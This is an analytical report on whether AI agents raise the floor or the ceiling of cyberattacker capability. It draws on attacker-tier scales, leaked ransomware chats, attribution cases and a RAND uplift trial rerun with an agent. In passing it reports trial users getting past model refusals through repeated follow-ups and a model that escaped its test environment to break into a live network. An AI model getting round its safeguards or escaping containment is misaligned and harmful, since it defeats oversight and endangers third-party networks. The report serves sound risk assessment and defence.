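# Whether AI agents help unskilled or elite cyberattackers more

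## Attacker tiers, and what raising the floor or the ceiling means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, taking an action on a computer, reading the result and picking the next action. During 2025 and 2026, agents became able to do much of the work of breaking into computer networks. The American defence consultancy Booz Allen tested models for *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) and reported that a leading model can now carry out every stage of an intrusion on a real network by itself. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

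It is less clear which attackers gain most. Researchers use "uplift" to mean an attacker's gain in success, speed or scale from AI. The floor is what the least skilled attackers can do, and the ceiling is what the most capable can do. AI raises the floor if uplift goes mainly to people who could not attack before, and the ceiling if it goes mainly to the best state and criminal teams. Both can happen at once, and ordinary criminal crews may gain more than either group. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, split the question by attack phase and type of attacker in *Hacking with AI* (2024). *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a controlled trial, still reported a significant gap in knowledge of how the risk varies across attackers, especially those below expert level.

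Defenders need an answer because the two cases call for different work. A crowd of weak attackers tries known methods on everyone, so defenders can counter them by installing fixes quickly, requiring a second login factor and automating the handling of alerts. A few much stronger teams will get past those measures, so against them an organisation has to divide its network, restrict who can reach sensitive data and plan for an intruder who is already inside. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of how AI developers can protect their secrets, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judged that measures against amateurs and opportunists add minimal operational burden. Measures against leading state services would probably reshape how the organisation works, and some might need government help.

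### The three tiers and the operational capacity scale

Sorting attackers into three tiers by skill, money and staff is enough for most purposes. Unskilled individuals have little training and depend on tools that other people wrote. Criminal crews are small professional teams that make their living from extortion, fraud or stolen data. Elite teams work for intelligence services or belong to the few best criminal groups, and have the resources to spend months on one target.

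RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study of how thieves might steal an AI model's trained parameters, uses a finer scale with five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each level describes an operation by the human effort it is roughly comparable to.

| Level | Comparable human effort | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
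| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
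| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Unskilled individuals fall in OC1, criminal crews in OC2 and OC3, and state teams in OC4 and OC5. OC3 is hard to place in a single tier because it includes many world-famous criminal groups, some of which belong with the elite, as well as disgruntled employees, who have little money but start with insider access. RAND treats the levels as thresholds along a continuum. They classify operations rather than people, so a capable group that launches untargeted attacks across the internet is running an OC2 operation.

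Because the OC scale is based on comparable effort, a lone person whose agents do the work of ten experienced professionals over several months has run something close to an OC3 operation. We can therefore describe uplift as a move up the scale with the same people and money. The scale works poorly at the very bottom, because OC1 covers everything up to a person with some professional expertise. A complete beginner who becomes a competent hobbyist stays in OC1, even though that change matters most to people worried about AI raising the floor.

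### The stages of an intrusion, and where skill has been scarce

Booz Allen divides an intrusion into seven stages. In reconnaissance, attackers scan the target and gather information about it. In initial access, they get in, for instance through a deceptive email, a stolen password or a software flaw. They then establish a foothold that lets them return. In credential access, they collect passwords and keys, and in privilege escalation, they turn an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's. In lateral movement, they move from the first machine to others in the same network. The last stage is the objective, typically control of the system that governs the whole organisation's accounts, which they can then use for theft or extortion.

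Some of these stages have always been harder than others. In a 2024 study, RAND asked security experts how likely an operation at each level was to succeed with a given technique against an average technology company with commonplace defences. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. In the table below, a zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the vendor knows of it or has a fix.

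| Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a flaw that has a published fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Widening access once inside | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
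| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a recruit inside the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The experts gave amateurs roughly even odds of getting in with stolen passwords, deceived staff or unpatched software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these methods succeed mainly because of human and process failures on the defender's side. Once inside, amateurs had a 20 to 40 per cent chance of widening their access, compared with more than 80 per cent for a syndicate. They also had almost no chance of finding a new flaw. On these figures, a tool that writes a better deceptive email helps a beginner less than one that helps with the steps after the first login.

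Syndicates already score 5 in the table at widening access, so AI can mostly save them time there, but they lack a steady supply of zero-days. State teams score 5 on nearly every computer intrusion technique, so AI could hardly raise their success rate against an average company. Any uplift would have to appear as more targets, faster work or success against unusually well-defended ones. Bribery and planted recruits are scarce because they take money, patience and legal cover, and a language model supplies none of these directly.

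The scores are rounded impressions of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about the lower three levels than about OC4 and OC5. The scores also predate capable agents. But they fit the account in *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can carry out attacks. *Offense at Scale* names vulnerability research, the development of working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and repeated probing of complex systems as the steps where specialists have been the bottleneck. Many defences rely on what the company calls attacker scarcity. A software firm with fifty staff rarely faces an expert intruder, however weak its security, because the experts have more valuable targets. Agents that did the specialist steps cheaply would remove that protection, even if they couldn't run a whole intrusion alone.

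### Four measures of who gains

Much of the disagreement over who gains most comes from people measuring different things. Take some invented numbers.

Suppose 1,000 novices each attempt one attack a year, and each success costs the victim $20,000. AI raises their success rate from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, so their successes rise from 10 to 100 and the harm from $200,000 to $2 million. Suppose also that ten elite crews each run ten operations a year, half of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million. With AI, each crew runs fifteen operations and still succeeds half the time, so successes rise from 50 to 75 and the harm from $500 million to $750 million.

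Novices gain far more relative to their own starting point, since their harm grows tenfold and the elite crews' grows by half. But the elite crews add about 139 times as much total harm, $250 million compared with $1.8 million from the novices. Whether the gap between the tiers has narrowed depends on the unit. Novices used to succeed one-fiftieth as often as elite crews and now succeed one-fifth as often, so the gap in success rates has narrowed. In dollars it has widened, from just under $500 million to $748 million. The hardest operation anyone can carry out has not changed, because the elite crews are running more of the operations they could already run, not ones that no crew could have managed before.

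A person who reads that AI "helps novices most" may wrongly draw conclusions about the $250 million from the tenfold figure. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. The comparison also depends heavily on the example's assumption that the number of novices stays fixed. Each novice adds $1,800 of expected harm, so it would take about 139,000 of them to match the crews' extra $250 million. The original thousand could also match it if each success cost about $2.5 million, as might happen if beginners started to shut down hospitals or factories. The view that the floor matters most therefore depends on expecting either a very large inflow of new attackers or much worse damage per attack.

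Real losses also vary more than those in the example. The Global Initiative, a research network that studies organised crime, puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya attack at no less than $10 billion. NotPetya was destructive software disguised as ransomware that spread from Ukraine to more than 100 countries, and governments and researchers attribute it to a Russian military unit. Its cost was forty times the harm that AI added through the elite crews above, and the attackers had no AI agents. One additional event of that size would outweigh any change in the averages. The floor may matter too, since much of the damage came from software that copied itself far past its intended targets, and a less careful attacker with a borrowed tool could cause the same damage.

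### Where the main positions differ

The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes the best-known case that AI raises the floor in his essay *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*. He was responding to a June 2026 warning by the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The heads of its cyber agencies said that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Schneier argues that computers separate ability from skill. When the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate in 1998 that they could take down the internet in half an hour, their claim rested on real expertise. "Script kiddies", people who run attack tools they do not understand, later showed that attackers could have the ability without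 the expertise, and AI extends that ability to far more people.

Schneier adds that doctors know how to poison people but rarely do it, because the long training that teaches the skill also teaches a code of conduct. People who get the ability from a machine skip that training. This argument is about the number of attackers and their character, both of which the invented example held constant. Schneier concedes that every model does better in skilled hands, so the essay is compatible with large gains for elite attackers.

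Its weakest step may be the claim that small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards, do as well as the leading commercial ones. In Lawfare the same month, Tom Uren judged that open-weight models speed up expert users but that attackers cannot simply ask one to run a fully automated campaign. If Uren is right, open-weight models in mid-2026 were helping people who already had skill. How long that lasts depends on how fast these models improve.

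Irregular's article *Frontier AI is empowering the least capable cyber actors* calls the implications for top-tier hackers "less clear". This seems slightly at odds with the company's own argument about scarcity, because if a shortage of specialists limits attacks, a state service with more targets than specialists should gain too. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) forecasts that agents will first cut the labour cost of attacks for states and sharpen the competition between them, although fear of escalation will still hold states back. It expects criminal groups and weaker states to follow as costs fall. The two positions differ partly over timing, so evidence from a single year could support either.

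Google's threat analysts emphasize the gap between attacker tiers. In September 2026 they warned that criminals and state-sponsored attackers increasingly use AI to automate and scale their operations, as Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. Nation-state-level reach in this sense means volume, and an attacker can have it without being able to carry out the most difficult attacks a state can.

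The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), which drew on advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, takes the most cautious position. It found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations. It did not conclude that AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because any rise in recorded attacks could have come from AI, something unrelated or better detection. The report identified no fully autonomous attack in the real world, but Booz Allen has since described one from July 2026, in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. It is still difficult to establish how much AI has contributed to attacks, both overall and within each attacker tier.

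### What each kind of evidence can and cannot see

Controlled trials and model tests are the only sources that can isolate the effect of AI, because researchers can give it to one group and withhold it from another. However, they are less realistic than actual attacks. Most tests have examined single skills, as Bengio and colleagues note, and good results with access to a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot read. Test networks often lack live defenders. Researchers also cannot recruit an intelligence service's best team, so trials are most informative about the floor and the middle. Many of the testers are AI developers that sell models or firms such as Irregular whose business is evaluation.

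Posts on underground forums show what criminals want, buy and complain about. They also contain a lot of boasting and bad information, and sellers of poor tools have reason to exaggerate. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a June 2026 survey of these sources, notes that sophisticated attackers rarely share anything there and that few posts describe a specific attack that outsiders can check.

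The most detailed source is the account data of AI companies, whose staff can read what an attacker asked a model to do. They cannot see attackers who run open models on private machines, and they see only part of an attack spread over several providers. Even complete logs have to be sorted into categories, which can miss important behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could match all 13,873 malicious actions in one of its datasets to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, but the catalogue had no entry for the behaviour that set the most dangerous users apart, such as letting an agent run the whole sequence and change course unaided. The companies also choose what to release, and a report of misuse can embarrass a company but also advertise how powerful its model is and how alert its staff are.

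Incident responders, who investigate attacks for the victims, work from the traces an intruder leaves behind. They see real damage, but often cannot tell whether a person or an agent ran the commands. They also see only a small sample of attacks. The survey cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15 per cent of cybercrime to law enforcement, and many cases that do come to light are never investigated deeply enough to establish whether AI played a part. Incident response firms also sell protection against the threats they describe.

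All of these sources except the trials depend on someone detecting the attacker, and skilled attackers are harder to detect. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of known cases will therefore make AI look more like a beginner's tool than it is, unless elite teams have become careless. Investigators have always relied on some carelessness, and even state teams have made mistakes that revealed their presence or identity.

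## How intrusion crews worked and were exposed before AI agents

Most of what outsiders know about how criminal crews work internally comes from leaked chat logs. Conti and Black Basta both ran ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Conti declared its support for the Russian government on 25 February 2022, a day after the invasion of Ukraine. Two days later a Ukrainian security researcher began posting the gang's internal messages. Gray, Cable and colleagues analysed 168,624 of them, the earliest from June 2020, in *Money Over Morals* (2023). Former Conti members founded Black Basta in April 2022. In February 2025 an unidentified person using the name ExploitWhispers released about 200,000 of Black Basta's messages, written between September 2023 and September 2024.

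Conti operated before ChatGPT existed, and Black Basta's members used it mainly as a chatbot. Their logs therefore show how crews divided the work when people still had to do almost every step.

### Staff and pay at Conti and Black Basta

A Conti manager called "Mango" counted 62 staff on 18 July 2021 and 87 on salary twelve days later, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Headcount fluctuated from month to month because staff often left and the leaders sometimes dismissed people after a security scare. SC Media's *Conti, Trickbot cybercrime group leader unmasked* reported that German police estimated that Trickbot, a malware operation that shared managers with Conti, had more than 100 members at times. Gray and colleagues found a message in which Mango set out a monthly budget for his teams. The table adds the average per person.

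| Team | People | Monthly pay | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works) | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Gathering public information | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team (one person had not started) | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Krebs on Security found that most employees earned a modest $1,000 to $2,000 a month, though Mango said that programmers who did well could earn $5,000 to $10,000. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* (2022) reports that negotiators earned commissions of 0.5 to 1 per cent of the ransom.

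Gray and colleagues traced $21.9 million into bitcoin addresses that members had given for their salaries. Mango's budget would account for only about $2.9 million over the twenty months of the logs, so most of the money went to other teams or to better-paid people. The researchers also found $77.9 million in confirmed and likely ransom income, a total they think is incomplete. Even that total is more than double the $31.2 million of expenses they could identify.

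Black Basta was smaller. Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues (2025), in *Behind Black Basta*, counted 49 accounts, of which 21 were active for 250 days or more and several for a single day. The leader, "gg", wrote 83,450 of the messages, roughly two-fifths of the total. Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* identifies three of the 49 accounts as the same programmer, so the group had slightly fewer people than accounts. It listed about 580 victims on its website in under three years.

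Pay at Black Basta was far more unequal than at an ordinary firm. Analyst1's *Inside BlackBasta* (2025) found that people hired to phone victims earned about $5 per answered call, or $20 to $50 on a good day. The negotiator "tinker" probably drew a salary plus 1 per cent of each ransom. The programmer "yy" received about 10 per cent of one ransom and 15 per cent of another. From a payment of nearly $6 million in May 2024, gg gave the others about 40 per cent to share. When an outside partner did the break-in, gg took only 20 per cent.

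### Routine work and scarce skill

Many of the salaried jobs consisted of following a procedure and reporting the result. "Bentley", who ran Conti's testing, told a new tester that the work was "not difficult, but monotonous". Microsoft updated its Defender antivirus about every four hours, and after each update the testers had to check again that Conti's malware could get past it. Administrators rented servers, registered domain names and chased overdue bills. Several times a week someone in the logs asked for money to renew a service, and Conti probably lost control of a batch of infected machines because of one forgotten payment.

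Black Basta had people who sorted the results of network scans, three who worked on cracking stolen passwords, and others who kept infected machines connected. Staff in both groups looked up victims' revenue to decide how much to demand.

An agent suits such work because the steps are known and software can check most of the results. Black Basta was already starting to automate its work with AI in 2024. Trellix found members using ChatGPT to write formal letters in English, fix a program that crashed, and rewrite malware in another programming language after security products had begun to detect it. Tinker said OpenAI's API was automating the search for victims' contact details.

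Other tasks depended on a few skilled people. Conti's offensive team used a single infected machine to take control of a whole network, and its members had to stay on call even over the New Year holiday. Good malware developers were scarce too. After police took down Qakbot, the malware Black Basta had used to get into networks, the group took a year to develop a replacement, and gg blamed the delay on a less able programmer. The same programmer was offered 5 per cent of the takings, plus a $100,000 bonus after the first victim, to work on a new ransomware program.

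Salaries are a poor guide to which skills were scarce. Reverse engineers need expertise, yet they had the lowest average pay of Mango's established teams. Conti recruited through ordinary job sites and did not tell every recruit what the work was for. Check Point Research describes a programmer who built the server software for Trickbot and believed it was for an advertising business. Ransom shares are a better guide, and they went to the leader, the main programmer and whoever had broken in.

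An agent that took over testing, server administration and victim research would therefore save a crew like Conti only a modest part of its income. Small crews would gain more, because they could have the support staff of a large crew without recruiting, training and managing dozens of strangers. They would also write fewer internal messages that someone could leak, like the ones that exposed Conti and Black Basta. They would still need someone or something able to do the offensive team's job.

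### How leaks put names to aliases

In August 2021, six months before the main leak, a disgruntled Conti affiliate, an outside partner who carried out break-ins for a share of the ransom, posted the gang's training materials and the addresses of its control servers on a criminal forum. In 2025, German police named the Russian Vitaly Kovalev as "Stern", the head of Conti and Trickbot, according to SecurityWeek's *Alleged Conti, TrickBot Gang Leader Unmasked*.

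In August 2022 the US government offered up to $10 million for information on five Conti aliases, including "tramp". In the Black Basta logs, another former Conti member identified gg as Tramp. ExploitWhispers then named gg as Oleg Nefedov and published his passport details and travel history. Computer Weekly reported that Armenian authorities had arrested Nefedov on 21 June 2024, and that gg posted nothing from that day until 2 July. gg then told a colleague about being arrested abroad and getting out with official Russian help.

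ExploitWhispers supplied both the dossier and the logs, and claimed to be punishing the group for attacking Russian banks, though Trellix found no evidence of such attacks. Someone with a grudge could have made false claims about the leader, but the arrest is on record in Armenia, and the logs contain a first-hand account of it. European police later put Nefedov on their most-wanted list, according to CyberScoop's *Black Basta’s alleged ringleader identified as authorities raid homes of other members*.

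Payments could also expose a crew. Gray and colleagues traced $4.3 million from addresses in the Conti logs to Gemini, a regulated American cryptocurrency exchange, and $2.9 million to Binance. Both exchanges check their customers' identities, so investigators with a court order can ask who owned the receiving account. The money that salaried staff cashed out there is therefore easier to trace than ransoms sent through laundering services.

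### From Shanghai logins to Unit 61398

State teams have fewer disgruntled affiliates, so investigators have had to work from traces of the intrusions. The best-known example is *APT1* (2013), in which the American security firm Mandiant traced attacks on 141 victims since 2006 to a Chinese army unit.

APT1's intruders reached their victims through computers they had already hacked outside China. Mandiant observed 1,905 of their logins to these computers. In more than 97 per cent of them, the connection came from an internet address registered in Shanghai and the intruder's own machine was set to simplified Chinese. Many of the addresses belonged to blocks assigned to the Pudong New Area, where the Chinese army's Unit 61398 has a building of 130,663 square feet. Cluley notes in *Unit 61398* that the unit trained its staff in computer security and required them to know English. APT1 mostly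 attacked organisations that work in English.

Mandiant also tracked three individuals, one of whom used the alias "UglyGorilla". In January 2004, someone using that alias asked on a Chinese military forum whether China had cyber troops. Later that year the same person registered a web domain that the group later used in attacks, and in 2007 signed malware with the alias. In 2011 hackers published the user database of rootkit.com, a forum about hidden malware. UglyGorilla's entry contained the same email address as the domain registration, and UglyGorilla had opened the account from one of the group's Shanghai IP address ranges. Another online profile gave the name Wang Dong. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398, including a Wang Dong who used the alias UglyGorilla.

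Mandiant thought that China's censorship had encouraged some of this carelessness. China blocked Facebook and Twitter, and the intruders could reach them most easily through the servers they used for attacks. Doing so connected their private accounts to their work.

The evidence that the crew worked from Shanghai is stronger than the evidence that it belonged to Unit 61398. Thousands of people in Pudong could have used those address blocks, and the link to the unit rests on a match of place, mission, skills and resources. Mandiant conceded that another secret organisation with the same mission and equipment might be working next door, but thought this far-fetched. China called the report "groundless", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?*. The indictment supports Mandiant's conclusion, although no court has tried the officers.

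### The case against Park Jin Hyok

In June 2018 the FBI filed a criminal complaint in Los Angeles against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, and a court unsealed it that September. The complaint covers the destructive attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017.

The FBI first had to show that one group was behind all three attacks. Its affidavit cites code that reappears in malware from different attacks, internet addresses the attackers used more than once, and a shared set of email and social media accounts. The attackers had used these accounts to research their targets and send deceptive messages. Several were in the name of "Kim Hyon Woo", who the FBI concluded was invented.

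Park's real name came from a different set of accounts. He had worked in the Chinese city of Dalian for Chosun Expo, a company that the FBI describes as a front for the North Korean government. Chosun Expo also did ordinary programming for paying customers, and Park used some of its business accounts under his real name. The FBI linked him to the invented Kim Hyon Woo because the two sets of accounts had been in contact, shared an encrypted file, and been used from the same internet addresses.

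This work needed legal powers Mandiant did not have. Investigators obtained about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 accounts and sent 85 requests for evidence to foreign governments. The complaint is convincing about who controlled the accounts but less specific about what Park personally did in each attack. North Korea says Park does not exist, and there has been no trial.

The thieves in the Bangladesh case, who tried to move close to $1 billion, also made a mistake that cost them money but gave no hint of who they were. Officials told Reuters that a request to send $20 million to a Sri Lankan foundation misspelled the word as "fandation", which led a bank handling the transfer to query it.

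### What each mistake gives defenders

An operator's mistake can help defenders notice an intrusion (detection) or work out which person, group or state is responsible (attribution). The table sorts eight common mistakes by how much they help with each.

| Mistake | Example | Detection | Attribution | Seen in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused infrastructure | Black Basta's leader planned to return to a host he had used for 15 years | Strong once someone publishes the addresses | Strong for the group | Crews and state teams |
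| Personal accounts | UglyGorilla's email address; Park's business accounts | Weak | Strongest for a person | Mainly state teams here |
| Working hours and language | APT1's Chinese settings; Black Basta's weekday routine | Weak | Suggests a country or region | Crews and state teams |
| Typing errors and noisy actions | "Fandation"; a login that a victim's employee noticed | Strong | Weak | Crews and state teams |
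| Reused code | Shared code in the Sony and WannaCry attacks | Strong, as security products can search for it | Moderate, since others can copy it | Crews and state teams |
| Exposed servers | LockBit's leaked database | Strong | Strong for aliases | Crews |
| Leaks by insiders | Conti's affiliate; probably Black Basta | Strong, if tools leak too | Strong for aliases and sometimes names | Mainly crews |
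| Errors in cashing out | Conti salaries sent to Gemini | None | Strong for a person | Crews, and states that steal money |

When intruders make a mistake that reveals them, defenders can act while the attack is under way. A Black Basta member accidentally logged in to a computer that a victim's employee was using, and the employee saw an alert. The intruder tried to cover up the mistake by having ChatGPT write a message that passed the login off as a routine network check. Published traces help other organisations later, and *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) announced the release of 3,000 of them with Mandiant's report.

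Working hours are limited evidence of an attacker's identity. Yoshikawa and colleagues found that Black Basta's messages fell mostly between 8:00 and 19:00 from Monday to Friday and dropped sharply until mid-January, in line with Russia's long New Year holiday. Investigators can infer a region from this pattern, but millions of people keep the same hours. A defender without leaked messages sees only login times on the victim's network, which are fewer and easier to disguise.

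A crew can keep its old habits after changing its name. In 2024 gg wanted a new brand that researchers could not connect to Black Basta, and warned a programmer that copying the design of an older control panel would help with attribution. Yet in the same conversation gg proposed using the familiar hosting provider. Cloudflare's *Black Basta’s blunder* (2025) found that the group also followed a consistent process to set up its infrastructure accounts. *Inside LockBit* (2025) matched usernames in a leaked database from another ransomware group with those in an earlier leak, and concluded that at least seven members had returned after a police takedown. The database also held users' passwords in plain text.

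Crews have trouble recovering from such exposure. In Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked*, a Trellix researcher said Black Basta's members would struggle to reuse their methods, hosts, tools or wallets without researchers connecting the new attacks to them.

None of the eight examples is about an unskilled individual. Few people write forensic studies of small attacks, and a lone beginner has no colleagues to leak the chats and little infrastructure to reuse. Beginners probably make many easily detected mistakes and use their own accounts more often than professionals do, but these cases cannot show how common either habit is. Leaks have also exposed hacking done for governments. In February 2024, someone published internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government clients.

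### Planted evidence in the Olympic Destroyer attack

Attackers know which traces investigators look for, and some plant false ones. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, destructive software that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disabled the organisers' systems. The official website went down, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Within days, security companies had found similarities to malware from North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

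The most persuasive clue pointed to Lazarus, the North Korean group that researchers hold responsible for the Sony attack. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden block of data in the files they produce, recording which versions of the tools were used. In one Olympic Destroyer file, this block was identical to one in older Lazarus malware. In March 2018, the Russian security company Kaspersky found that the block indicated tools from the 1990s, while the rest of the file relied on features that did not exist then. Someone had copied the block from the Lazarus file, probably to mislead investigators.

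Better evidence came from outside the file. Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security company FireEye, told Wired that he started with a booby-trapped document connected with the attack. He traced the servers behind it and similar documents to a web domain that hackers had used against American state election systems in 2016. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over Olympic Destroyer and the NotPetya attack. Russia had a motive because the Olympic authorities had barred its athletes from competing under their own flag over state-run doping.

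Kaspersky's finding makes any clue that an attacker can edit shortly before an attack less reliable, such as a language setting, a code comment or a borrowed routine. Working hours are harder to fake because the team has to keep them up for months. Records that other people hold, such as a domain registration from 2004, a bank's customer file or a provider's login history, are the hardest to forge because they existed before the attacker had any reason to falsify them. The Olympic attackers disguised their software carefully, but they could not erase the records that linked their servers to earlier operations.

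## A controlled trial of novices and technical users, and its rerun with agents

Leaked chats and indictments reveal little about beginners, but a controlled trial can study them directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to run one on people below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues set 157 participants challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had access to AI.

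The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden tokens. They included three attack chains, each a series of questions that led participants through a whole operation. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used the models as chatbots, asking for advice and then acting on it themselves.

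On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant.

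The speed figures compare only people who finished. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times make the AI group look slower, and the real gain in speed could be larger than the trial measured.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured both the safeguards and the abilities of 2025's commercial models. An attacker using an open-weight model would have met fewer refusals but had a weaker assistant.

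### Onboarding uplift

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave beginners some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, but helped them less with carrying out the later steps. A beginner may not know which tool to open or what its output means, and a chatbot can usually explain that in one reply because it is general knowledge. Later steps depend more on how the particular machine behaves, and the user has to notice the relevant details and report them to the chatbot.

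The education study *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one learner with no experience of penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses) who used an AI tool on capture-the-flag tasks. It concluded that the tool made it easier to start, mainly by giving the learner a structured orientation. One learner is very little evidence, but the result is consistent with the RAND trial.

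Onboarding uplift, which fades after the opening questions, affects the number of attackers more than their strength. In RAND's 2024 expert scores, amateurs did worse after the first login than before it, and onboarding uplift does little to help them at that stage. It could still persuade more people to try, so Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers concentrate on preventing new would-be attackers.

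### Why 157 people cannot rank the tiers

The trial was too small to show that AI helps novices most, although they gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5. For a rough calculation, suppose half the participants were novices. The trial would then have about 39 novices with AI, 39 without, and the same numbers of technical participants. If about half of each group finished the chain, the gain within either tier would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 22 points. The novices' 18-point gain would then be compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of 40 points.

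The comparison between tiers is even less certain, because it combines the noise from all four groups. The observed difference is 13 points, and its margin of error would be about 31. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points, a trial would need about 460 people in each group, or nearly 1,900 in total, which is twelve times the size of this one. Other completion rates would change these numbers somewhat, but not enough to make the comparison reliable.

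The difficulty of the chains made AI's effect even harder to detect, because a trial can detect it only on tasks that some people finish and others do not. Almost no one finished the harder chains, and if many technical participants could finish the easiest one unaided, they had little room to improve on it.

A biology trial had the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work that models the steps for producing a virus. About four people with AI completed the workflow (5.2 per cent), compared with about five with ordinary internet access (6.6 per cent), so the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

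The RAND trial gives good evidence for the narrower claim that, in late 2025, a commercial chatbot did not enable beginners, or even fairly technical people, to complete a difficult attack chain in a working day.

### The same challenges with an agent

That finding was out of date within months. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour. The human participants had eight hours for the harder ones and almost never solved them. Model use for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

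The two results are compatible because an agent does the work that the chatbot left to its user. Someone with a chatbot has to decide what to ask, judge whether the answer makes sense, run the command, recognise a failure and describe it accurately. An agent does all of this in a loop, and the person only supplies the goal. A chatbot's uplift therefore depends heavily on the user's skill and patience, much more than an agent's does.

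Differences in reliability on each step grow over a long chain. In a hypothetical chain of ten steps, where failing any step ends the attempt, a user who gets each step right 80 per cent of the time finishes about 11 per cent of attempts. If a chatbot raises the success rate on each step to 90 per cent, the user finishes about 35 per cent, so most attempts still fail. An agent that reaches 99 per cent on each step by retrying finishes about 90 per cent.

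The rerun introduced both an agent and newer models. Separating their effects would require running the 2025 models as agents and giving people the 2026 models as chatbots. Better models probably account for a good part of the gain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of security task a model could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

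The researchers also did not recruit any novices for the rerun. Because their own prompts were simple, they inferred that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same. This is reasonable for the challenges, although Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people would find installation daunting. The rerun did not test whether novices could do the other things a real attacker has to do, such as choosing a target, getting past a model's refusals and turning access into money.

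If the inference holds, the agent brings every user to the same success rate, and each person's uplift is the difference between that rate and their success rate without the agent. Novices gain more than technical users on the easiest chain, where they started lower, and about the same on the harder chains, where both groups started near zero. An expert who could already solve the challenges would only save time. On tasks of this difficulty, then, agents mainly help people who couldn't already do them, at least when we measure uplift by success rate rather than damage done.

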